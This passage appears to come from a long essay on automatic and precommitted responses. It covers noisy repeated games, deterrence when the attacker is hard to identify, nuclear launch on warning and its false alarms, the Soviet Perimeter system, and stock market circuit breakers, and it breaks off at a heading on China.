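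The harshest such threat is a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. It works well between players who never make mistakes, because nobody triggers it. If each side defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the probability that both get through a round without error is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The chance that cooperation ends in any given round is therefore 0.0199, so it lasts about 50 rounds on average (1 divided by 0.0199). By round 35 it has ended for half of all pairs.

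If both players instead wait for two bad rounds in a row, the average rises to about 2,600 rounds. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, which fails if a sensor sticks in the wrong position, because it will then report two bad rounds as easily as one.

A penalty may have to be carried out even when everyone suspects that the signal that triggered it is false. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has cheated or that demand has slumped. When the price falls below a set level, the firms return to competitive output for a fixed period and then resume the agreement. If this deters all cheating, every such price war is a false trigger, caused by weak demand. The firms must still carry it out, because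 cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices.

Their punishment ends, however, which makes the errors bearable. Suppose each firm earns 10 a month while the cartel holds and 4 a month in a price war, and that a slump starts a war in 5 per cent of the months when the cartel holds. The cartel then lasts an average of 20 months between wars. If each war lasts nine months, a firm earns about 8.1 a month in the long run. If the first war never ended, the firm would earn 4 a month from then on. The firms do best when wars are just long enough to make cheating unprofitable.

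The best-known limited punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. It copes badly with noise, since one accidental defection can set off a long series of alternating retaliations. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoners-Dilemma*, compared three remedies. A generous player lets some defections go unpunished. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. A third strategy, Pavlov, changes its move whenever the last one scored poorly. Generosity did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, contrition did even better against players that had, and Pavlov was not robust.

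In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory behaved in a repeated game. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. Each round had a 7 in 8 chance of being followed by another. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1 in 8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

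Noise made people more patient. Where the rewards could support cooperation, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated what each would earn against that mix.

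| Strategy | Expected points when cooperation gives the partner 3 | Expected points when it gives the partner 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Grim, after three bad rounds in a row | 1.79 | 29.23 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (retaliate only after two defections in a row) | 1.53 | 29.67 |

When cooperation was valuable, Grim earned about a fifth less than tit-for-two-tats. Most of that loss came from punishing after one bad round rather than from punishing permanently, since the version that waited for three bad rounds recovered over 90 per cent of it. But the games lasted only about eight rounds on average. At this error rate, two players using Grim would stop cooperating after about four rounds, and two using the patient version after about a hundred. Few games were therefore long enough for the patient version's permanent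 punishment to matter.

Patience also has drawbacks. When cooperation was worth little, always defecting earned the most, and tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much. When cooperation was valuable, a player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73, slightly more than by playing tit-for-two-tats from the start, although hardly anybody tried this. Under a lenient rule, a calculating opponent can work out how many violations it can commit without punishment.

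The atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a project on reproducible research, lists one successful replication of the experiment, in 2016. The experiment still has limited relevance to severe penalties, because participants earned about $22 a session and could repair a mistake in the next round. A mistaken missile strike can't be undone, so the argument for waiting applies to such strikes more easily than the argument for forgiving.

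### When the culprit is uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the system identifies the attacker correctly. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) describe the case in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, which models a defender facing several possible attackers. The defender may see an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong party.

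In this model, an attacker strikes when its gain exceeds the rise in its expected punishment, which is the compliance condition again. But attackers also affect one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any alarm and suspects the others less. The others then attack more because it is safer. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier operations.

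Reducing false alarms always improves deterrence in this model. Each alarm becomes better evidence of guilt, so the defender retaliates more readily, and innocence becomes better protection against punishment. Other improvements can weaken deterrence. Detecting more attacks, for example, does harm if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute, because they make the evidence about other potential attackers less reliable.

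Better evidence can do harm even with a single suspect. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds in 75 per cent of cases when there is an attack and 25 per cent when there is not. The attacker's gain from an attack is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation, and the defender is willing to retaliate only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The attacker attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that proves guilt, but finds it in only a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the code is now more likely to be false, so the defender retaliates after only a third of those alarms, and attacks rise from a quarter of the time to a third.

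This happens because the defender decides after seeing the evidence. If it had committed in advance to retaliate after slightly more than two-thirds of all alarms, attacking would never be worthwhile. But alarms would still sound a quarter of the time, and the defender would retaliate against an innocent party in about one period in six. In the model, the defender still gains from this commitment, because mistaken retaliation does it little harm and the victim never strikes back. If retaliating harmed the defender more, the commitment would soon fail the break-even formula.

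Baliga and colleagues find that commitment makes every attacker strike less often, even though their defender, unlike Schelling's, already wants to punish the guilty. But because commitment reduces attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous alarms are false, so after some of them the defender should retaliate less than it would without commitment.

A defending country gains most by threatening adversaries whose attacks are easy to attribute or who respond most to a greater risk of punishment, so it should not simply aim the threat at the most aggressive one. Wolitzky told MIT News that a reflex to retaliate against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity". It would also give Russia and China less reason to refrain from attacking, because they would expect to be blamed for others' attacks anyway.

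## What do launch on warning and the Soviet Perimeter system show?

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades preparing nuclear responses that had to begin within minutes and that nobody could undo. Under launch on warning, leaders act before the first warhead lands, so they have to trust their sensors. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the case in which warheads had already landed and its leaders were dead or unreachable.

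### The case for launching before impact

Both countries kept many of their missiles in fixed underground silos. An attacker that could destroy enough of them before they were launched might hope to escape the worst of the retaliation. Launch on warning removes that hope, because the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. Podvig (2006) mentions in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that a country that can launch after a warning also has less reason to strike first for fear of losing its missiles. The drawback is that leaders must rely on whatever the warning system reports, under procedures that favour speed.

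American officials saw the drawback of launch on warning early. The National Security Archive (2019), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, describes a White House study from the late 1950s or 1960. The study noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and questioned whether the United States should launch missiles solely because a warning system reported an attack. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

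Opinion shifted once warning satellites could give almost half an hour's notice. In 1970 Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, argued that the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He wanted the capability, though not necessarily a doctrine of using it. As Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, he supported adding such an option to the nuclear war plan, and it was added on 1 October 1979. A Pentagon review called the option an interim measure to strengthen deterrence and said it could not replace making the missiles less vulnerable.

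William Odom, a military aide on the White House staff, urged his superiors to cancel the option in a memo that probably got no further than his boss. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also thought the planned response would achieve little and could provoke a major Soviet strike, since it was aimed at Soviet silos, which would be empty by then, and at some conventional military targets. If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them. These objections to the planned response apply even when the alarm is real, because a response fixed in advance can be the wrong one.

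Ronald Reagan kept launch on warning as an option but did not commit himself to it. Under his National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13) of 1981, it was American policy not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. The directive did require the armed forces to be ready to launch their bombers on warning, because commanders could recall them.

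American officials wanted Moscow to be uncertain about launch on warning, which is almost the reverse of what the theory of precommitment recommends. Schelling's driver wants the other driver to see him throw out the steering wheel. At a meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials favoured leaving the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw no disadvantage in appearing "irrational". The Air Force planned to make the capability more believable by firing a Minuteman, the main American silo missile, in response to a satellite warning, but the Pentagon cancelled the demonstration.

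Ambiguity about launch on warning works like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The attacker cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos, and the president does not have to launch them. But the attacker may guess wrong about what the president will do. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in arms talks with the Soviet Union, accepted in 1970 that Soviet uncertainty might help deter an attack, but he thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would on balance be dangerous.

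### From a sensor to the president

An American warning passes through up to three emergency conferences before anybody decides on a launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe the sequence:

1. One sensor system reports a possible attack. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate.
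2. If a second sensor system confirms the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If NORAD has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the president and the defence secretary.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt a coordinated response.

Nearly all warnings end at the first step. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessments. There is no public record of it ever holding a Missile Attack Conference.

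In a crisis, however, less sensor evidence is enough to conclude that an attack is under way. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two of these justified high confidence. During a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could provide the second indication. NORAD was even prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

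The time available for a decision depends on where the missiles come from and how much evidence leaders wait for. Many officials use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" interchangeably, but Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for acting when satellites or radar alone indicate an attack, and "launch under attack" for waiting until both do. The table gives the minutes available in each case, taken from the supplement to their paper, which uses estimates made in the 1980s.

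| Who receives the warning | Type of missile reported | Launch on warning: best guess (range) | Launch under attack: best guess (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based | 20 (15 to 25.5) | 15 (8 to 22.5) |
| United States | Submarine-launched | 3 (0 to 5.5) | 0 (0 to 2.5) |
| Russia | Land-based | 16 (9 to 23) | 11 (2 to 20) |
| Russia | Submarine-launched | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

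A missile attack from a submarine close to the coast may leave no time to launch on warning. The National Security Archive describes a 1981 Pentagon report that allowed three and a half minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on American command systems. The report found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. Launch on warning was therefore least likely to work against a surprise attack that gave the shortest notice.

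### The false alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch option entered the war plan, the Pentagon's command centre brought Odom into an emergency call. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have added Brown, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and the country's top general to the call. The officer considered it, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that he could have put the president on the line immediately, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision. He included the episode as background to his memo on the war plan.

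The best-known false alarm came five weeks later. On 9 November, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the alarm to software that simulated an attack for a computer test, rather than to a training tape loaded by mistake, as in the popular version. The simulation somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

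Accounts also differ on how far the alarm went. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter in a secret report, forwarded by Odom as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the dismissal at eight minutes. Brown had a motive to defend his department, but his explanation is specific: NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, while the radars that should have tracked them were working normally and had detected none.

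A famous story about the false alarm of November 1979 may describe the one of June 1980. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, recounted that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, but Kimball revised his essay in 2020, after new documents were released, and moved the call to 3 June 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo, supports the later date because it puts the June conference call in the early morning, which fits the 3 a.m. call. But Kimball still blames the simulation software, which caused the November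 alarm, so it is still unclear which alarm the story describes.

The June alarm started when a NORAD computer, whose routine messages normally reported "000" missiles, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, Strategic Air Command saw two submarine-launched missiles on its screens and soon a large number. Its bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The command centres also received data directly from the sensors, which showed no launches, so the commanders took no further action. The same fault recurred on 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests.

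Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that human safeguards would prevent any "irretrievable actions". That assurance did not cover the Soviets, who could mistake American precautions during a false alarm for preparations to attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

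On 26 September 1983, a newly installed Soviet warning system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Its satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, later said that he had defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, because nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". He kept a false warning from the people who would have decided whether to start a nuclear war. Nobody knows what they would have done, so it is uncertain whether he prevented one, as people often say. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment that went no further.

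The false alarm of 25 January 1995 probably went furthest toward a nuclear launch. Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The Russian leaders then decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues know of no other false alarm from a warning system that led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

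A machine would sometimes have done as well as the people did. In October 1979 and in 1983, a machine that required both satellites and radar to confirm an attack would also not have launched. In November 1979 and June 1980, a machine connected directly to the sensors would have detected no attack, but one connected to the faulty displays would have registered a massive one. The best protection was a second source of information that the fault had not affected. People helped because they looked for such a source and, in two cases, because they did not follow the procedure.

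### Estimating the risk of a mistaken launch

No false alarm has led to a launch, so estimates of the risk depend on models. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined a model of the warning and launch sequence with NORAD's data on false alarms. They estimated that, under a launch-on-warning posture, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50 per cent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. The estimate does not account for how often crises happen.

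The danger in such models is an alarm that nobody can resolve in time. If officers take y minutes on average to identify a false alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is

e^(−w/y).

Barrett and colleagues give 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of y. At that value, about 1 alarm in 300 would remain unresolved with 20 minutes to decide, and about 42 in 100 with 3 minutes. A system with 150 low-level alarms a year would have about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If all 12 looked like land-based missiles, which leave 20 minutes to decide, the chance of at least one remaining unresolved would be about 4 per cent. If all 12 looked like missiles from nearby submarines, which leave 3 minutes, about five would remain unresolved.

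These results depend heavily on what counts as an alarm. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference as a false alarm, because NORAD also uses these conferences to monitor real launches, such as Soviet missile tests. Using a definition that follows NORAD's, Marsh counted only six false alarms from 1978 through 1980. She also objected to the assumption that leaders would retaliate automatically if time ran out. She still found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack, where she considered it not very probable.

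Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by either the United States or Russia. Their main inputs were:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessments | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 | The Cuban missile crisis and a few possible others |
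| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch after a serious false alarm in calm times | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, average 33 | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
| The same chance during a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, average 50 | No cases |

Estimates of the yearly probability of a mistaken launch had a mean of 0.02 and a median of 0.009, and 90 per cent of them fell between 0.0002 and 0.07. When the researchers assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 0.01 and the median to 0.003.

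The two launch probabilities in the table strongly affect the result but are based on almost no evidence. For a crisis, the researchers treated every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For calm times they started from the same assumption, and the single decision not to launch in 1995 lowered the average from a half to a third. The other inputs are also weak. The alarm records were about 30 years old, the model assumes the Russian warning system is equivalent to the American one, and the estimate of how often crises occur relies heavily on the Cold War record. The researchers suspect that some inputs are too high, but also that the model omits many ways the system could fail. They trust the ranges and overall trends more than any particular figure.

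History is little help in checking the result. The researchers calculate that 37 years without an accidental war would rule out only a yearly risk above 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without an accidental war would still be 47 per cent.

The model may be more useful for comparing policies. If one country kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and the other believed it, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.005. If both did so, it would fall to 0.003. The number of alarms would stay the same, but officers would have more time to resolve them. But a promise to keep submarines away is hard to verify, and a country could exploit the other's trust by moving one close for a surprise attack.

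### Would waiting weaken deterrence?

Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp argue in *Launch Under Attack* (War on the Rocks) that the United States gains nothing from being able to launch early. If an attack is real, the country will retaliate anyway, so the option adds launches only when the warning is false. An early launch would not save American lives either, because the incoming warheads would still land.

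Their argument requires enough American missiles to survive a Russian attack. They simulated attacks on all 400 American silos, assuming every Russian missile worked perfectly. An attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 American missiles, and an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles left about 102. They estimate that a strike launched on warning would use 300 missiles against Russian nuclear forces and leave 100 for other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the Russian silos would be empty, so the roughly 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

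Supporters of launch on warning can reply that deterrence depends on what an attacker expects. An American policy document that Podvig quotes claims that the ability to launch early "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes". An attacker might overrate its missiles' accuracy, or hope to kill the president and cut communications before anybody could order retaliation. Montoya and Kemp's simulations do not fully answer this argument, because they cover the silos but not the chain of command. But early launch is a poor remedy for an attack on the leadership, which could leave the president only a few minutes, or no time at all, to order a launch. Command posts that can survive an attack would deal with the danger more directly, without requiring anyone to act on an unconfirmed warning.

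The argument for waiting is weaker for Russia. Most American warheads that would survive a first strike are on submarines, while Russia depends more on vulnerable land-based missiles. Podvig found that even cutting each side to 500 alert warheads would not substantially reduce that vulnerability.

Official American wording has changed little since Reagan. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Montoya and Kemp quote, the United States keeps the capability to launch under attack but does not rely on it. Podvig objects to such assurances because the machinery and procedures remain in place, so leaders could change their minds within minutes if a warning looked serious enough.

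### How Perimeter worked

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how Perimeter worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Combined with later accounts, his description gives these steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a special radio station a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This activates the system.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by their light, radiation, shock waves in the ground and air pressure.
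3. Other equipment checks whether the station still has contact with the leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and there is no contact, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Their order fires command rockets, which fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit launch signals. The missiles then launch even if their own crews are dead.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket, which took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both flights, which seemed unremarkable at the time.

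Perimeter avoids the main weakness of launch on warning. No nuclear weapon exploded during the false alarms of 1979 to 1995, so none of those alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions. But the conditions are not independent, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could both set off the sensors and cut contact with the leadership. None of the conditions identifies the attacker, either.

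### Was it ever fully automatic?

In Blair's account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was "totally automated". But Valery Yarynich, one of the system's designers, saw the officers in the bunker as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to launch when half the world was already in ruins. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* takes Yarynich's view from a history by the journalist David Hoffman, but Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to press the button.

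Testimony from another designer, Viktor Surikov, may explain part of the disagreement. In a 1993 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), he said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, known as the "Dead Hand", to fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently while chief of the general staff, then rejected it on a general's advice, and it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, the Soviet Union had the command rockets and the bunker but not the fully automatic trigger, which would fit both the 1984 test and Yarynich's account. The evidence is thin, however, because the published record of the interview comes from the interviewer's notes and Russia has not released documents that could settle the question.

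The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, although a secret device cannot deter an enemy. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Yarynich and another of *Wired* magazine's sources, who explained that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after his death can wait to see whether a warning is real. If that was the purpose, only the Soviet leadership needed to know about the system. This explanation accounts for the secrecy and suggests that a guaranteed response can reduce the pressure to act early. But it comes from interviews given decades later, one of them with a man who had helped build the system.

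The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders by giving authority to more people. According to Blair, American commanders had advance permission to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

In a 2019 War on the Rocks article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand". They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea, although he supported AI in most other military uses. Montoya and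 Kemp point out that current American sensors cannot detect cruise missiles and hypersonic vehicles, and a faster decision does not help if the system never receives a warning.

### Pledges of human control

The United States has committed to keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The annual defence act that became law in December 2024 added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. The statement sets no penalties, and Congress can change it.

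In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to check that either country complied. A year later, the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to adopt a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

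These commitments specify who decides, but they don't address how much time or reliable information that person has. A president could order a launch after three minutes because of a faulty display without violating any of them.

Russia did not join the US–China statement. Its November 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the launch decision for the president. But it lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, so launch on warning remains possible. Russian politicians still use Perimeter as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position.

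## Do automatic trading halts calm markets or speed their fall?

Stock exchanges have had far more practice with automatic responses than nuclear forces have. Since 1988, American exchanges have used circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move by a set amount. In March 2020, these rules halted the US market four times in eight trading days.

Circuit breakers are automatic but not irrevocable, since a halt is only a pause and regulators can rewrite a rule that works badly. They are therefore evidence of how people behave when they can see an automatic response coming, but not of what happens when nobody can reverse it.

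### From Black Monday to the present rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that parts of the market had in effect halted in a disorderly way. It wanted exchanges to plan halts in advance instead of waiting for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The quotation and most of the history below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by American exchanges and several large trading firms.

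The main worry was liquidity, the ease of finding somebody to trade with at close to the current price. When prices fall very fast, potential buyers can't tell whether the cause is news, an error or a panic, and many withdraw. A halt gives them time to find out and place orders.

| Rules adopted | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%): one hour | 400 points (then 19%): two hours | None |
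| January 1997 | 350 points: 30 minutes | 550 points: one hour | None |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10%: up to one hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

The exchanges kept changing the thresholds because they set them first too low and then too high, and the present ones are a compromise. In January 1997 they expected a 350-point fall in the Dow to be a drop of about 5.4 per cent. The market then rose, and by 27 October, when the Dow set off the first halts under these rules, 350 points was only 4.5 per cent. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, found little sign that buyers had disappeared, and noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. In May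 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes without triggering the circuit breaker.

The halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. Their thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent from the previous day's close, so if the index closes at 6,000, the next day's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. A computer receives a new value of the index every second and sends a message when the index falls to a threshold, and the exchanges then halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. Nobody has to approve the halt. The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close.

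### Five seconds in May 2010

The most favourable evidence for halts comes from a five-second pause on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the official investigation. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

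That target created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them with each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the algorithm sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

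By 2:45:28 the E-mini's price had dropped more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in its market had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has an automatic safeguard called "stop logic". According to IFM (2011), it is meant to keep a fall from triggering stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a chosen level and so can push it down to the next person's level. Stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

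The pause probably helped. The fund's algorithm was still selling when prices began to recover, and it continued until about 2:51, so the recovery began because buyers came back. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, though it was praising its own safeguard. This was also only one event, and buyers might have returned a few seconds later without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

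Other pauses on the same afternoon did damage. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data. This was sensible for each firm, but at about 2:45 so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers, while the exchanges stayed open. Some orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids that nobody had expected to trade at. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices 60 per cent or more away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000.

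The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening, a remedy that most victims of an automatic system lack. But the prospect of cancellation made some firms hesitate to trade during the crash. They feared that one half of a matched purchase and sale would later be cancelled, leaving them holding the other. Regulators afterwards set clearer standards for which trades the exchanges would cancel.

### Pauses in single stocks, and August 2015

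After the flash crash, regulators and exchanges also introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the current rules, a share cannot trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a US government guide for investors. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. A share can slide slowly by 17 per cent over a day without triggering a pause, because the average falls too.

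On 24 August 2015 these pauses made prices less reliable. The S&P 500 fell about 5 per cent soon after the market opened, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. Specialist traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares in the baskets had paused or had not yet opened, so the traders could not calculate what a fund was worth or protect themselves by trading the shares it held. Many cut back their trading, and some funds that held large American companies briefly fell more than 20 per cent. The bands then paused trading in the funds as well, and paused some of them again because their prices were recovering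 too quickly.

Exchanges have since improved the auctions that restart trading. If an auction would produce a price too far from a reference price, the exchange can extend it and wait for more orders. In March 2020 two exchanges did this after market-wide halts, but Nasdaq did not yet do so. The MWCB Working Group found that funds whose auctions could not be extended were more likely to pause again within half an hour of reopening, though the funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways. The price bands still pause many stocks in a crisis. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28 per cent of stocks listed on the two main American exchanges paused at least once in March 2020, compared with 1.4 per cent in January.

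### Four trading days in China

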